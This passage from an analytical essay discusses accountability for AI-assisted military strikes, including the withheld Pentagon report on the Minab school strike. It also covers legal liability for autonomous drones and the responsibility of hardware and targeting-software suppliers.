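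Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff the Minab report would stay closed until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By that account, the report had been nearly finished for months and blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, according to O'Connor, almost nine months after the strike.

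#### Having records and being allowed to read them

A log that nobody can alter does little for accountability if the organisation under investigation also decides who may open it. Without the official records, outsiders disagree even about how many missiles hit the school. Just Security reports three strikes on the compound, Crust News reports two missiles, and Airwars reports at least two.

According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first strike, and the second hit that room. This timing raises the more serious question of whether someone released the later missiles after learning about the first impact, or planners had programmed them all in advance. If somebody had time to reassess, there may have been a failure of command during the attack as well as before it. Satellite images of the ruins can't show which happened, but launch logs and messages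 probably could.

| | Iran Air 655 | Zaporizhzhia | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Radar tapes and crew interviews | Wreckage and recovered software | Databases, imagery and interviews |
| Who could read them | Navy investigators | Ukrainian investigators; any launch records are in Russia | The inquiry and a handful of officers |
| What the public received | An unclassified report the next month | Officials' claims and photographs of two other drones | No official report by 26 November |

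Congress has tried to gain access to the investigation through legislation. The Senate's draft defence bill would hold back much of the money for Hegseth's travel until the Pentagon hands over the unredacted investigation, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds* (2026). The armed services committees of both chambers would receive it with all supporting documents, the Washington Times (2026) reports. The provisions adopted for the House's bill include a reporting requirement on the inquiry, according to House Armed Services Committee Democrats. The Pentagon has proposed letting the defence secretary withhold some unclassified records from release under public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

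Such a report may reveal how the US finds targets. That is a good reason to remove passages from the public version, but a much weaker reason to keep the report from the committees, which routinely handle classified material.

Before a network enters service, its owner should therefore decide who has the right to read its records. The rules can name an inspector general and the relevant committees, give them access within a fixed number of days, and require a public summary by a set date. A commander who wants to withhold something should have to ask someone outside the chain of command. The victims' side is not represented in these institutions, so a public summary with dates and reasons may be the only official account they get.

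### Who answers for the result

Some lawyers hold that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. On this view, those who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what it does and for taking precautions beforehand. They would be at fault, for example, for launching a drone that can't tell a tank of gas from a crowd.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that this view is incomplete. International criminal law generally requires intent tied to a particular attack, but the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently chose a category of object rather than the people who died. When a drone flies without a link, nobody sees what it selects, and often nobody can verify it afterwards. A commander whose system kills unforeseeably during that time is unlikely to be prosecuted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the Geneva expert group's draft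 does not solve this problem, because once a drone is jammed, only decisions made before launch matter for liability.

The argument depends heavily on the word "unforeseeably". The exact victims in Zaporizhzhia may have been unforeseeable, but anyone who sends an explosive drone to a city petrol station can expect people to be nearby. The argument is stronger for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, because even its operators may not know what it will encounter.

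Minab also shows that intent is hard to establish even when people make all the decisions. Just Security argues that a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, if nobody involved knew that the building was a school. But in September, according to Crust News, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed a war crime, and judged that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible.

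The sealed evidence is directly relevant to this disagreement. Just Security's analysis assumed that no commander had received a specific warning about the label. Commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings, but those warnings were about the age of the data, not the presence of a school, so bypassing them is better evidence of carelessness than of intent. A message in the sealed evidence that mentioned the school would completely change that assessment.

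Other rules don't require intent to hit civilians. Just Security points to Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, under which a service member commits an offence by negligently failing to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. A prosecutor would have to connect the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when a dozen people each relied on the others. A state can also be responsible for a violation by its forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

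Duties of this kind could close part of the gap that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes. If the rules require a commander to set the area and the permitted objects, check that the tests covered those conditions, and store a record before launch, a prosecutor can examine whether the commander did so even if the prosecutor doesn't know what the drone detected. Launching without a record would be an offence in itself. A commander who followed every rule couldn't be prosecuted under them, even if the drone killed civilians. The rules may then have been too weak, and the state that wrote them should be held responsible.

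Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants binding obligations for states and liability for the companies that build these systems. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, puts more weight on what happens after a strike. He told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

#### The position of suppliers

Nvidia told The New York Times that it doesn't sell these modules in Russia, that third-party resellers offer them widely, and that it can't track every device after sale. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found another Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile in August, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. Nvidia has a strong defence against blame for the choice of propane tanks as targets, because a general-purpose computer doesn't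 determine what its buyer trains it to find. Its defence on distribution is weaker, because investigators with a serial number can ask which reseller bought the module, and a manufacturer that keeps such records can help them trace it or stop supplying that reseller.

A company that builds targeting software, by contrast, knows how the software ranks sites and what checks it leaves out. If Palantir is right that spotting bad data in Maven is not its job, the buyer has to give that job to somebody else and tell users who has it. Lewis similarly argues that suppliers don't provide features that prevent civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them.

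Liability should therefore depend on what each supplier knew and controlled. A vendor that conceals a known fault, or ships a version different from the one it tested, has a much weaker defence than one whose warning the buyer ignored. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the vendor's test results, fault reports and correspondence with the buyer. Vendors often protect such material as trade secrets, so the purchase contract should give investigators the right to read it after an incident.
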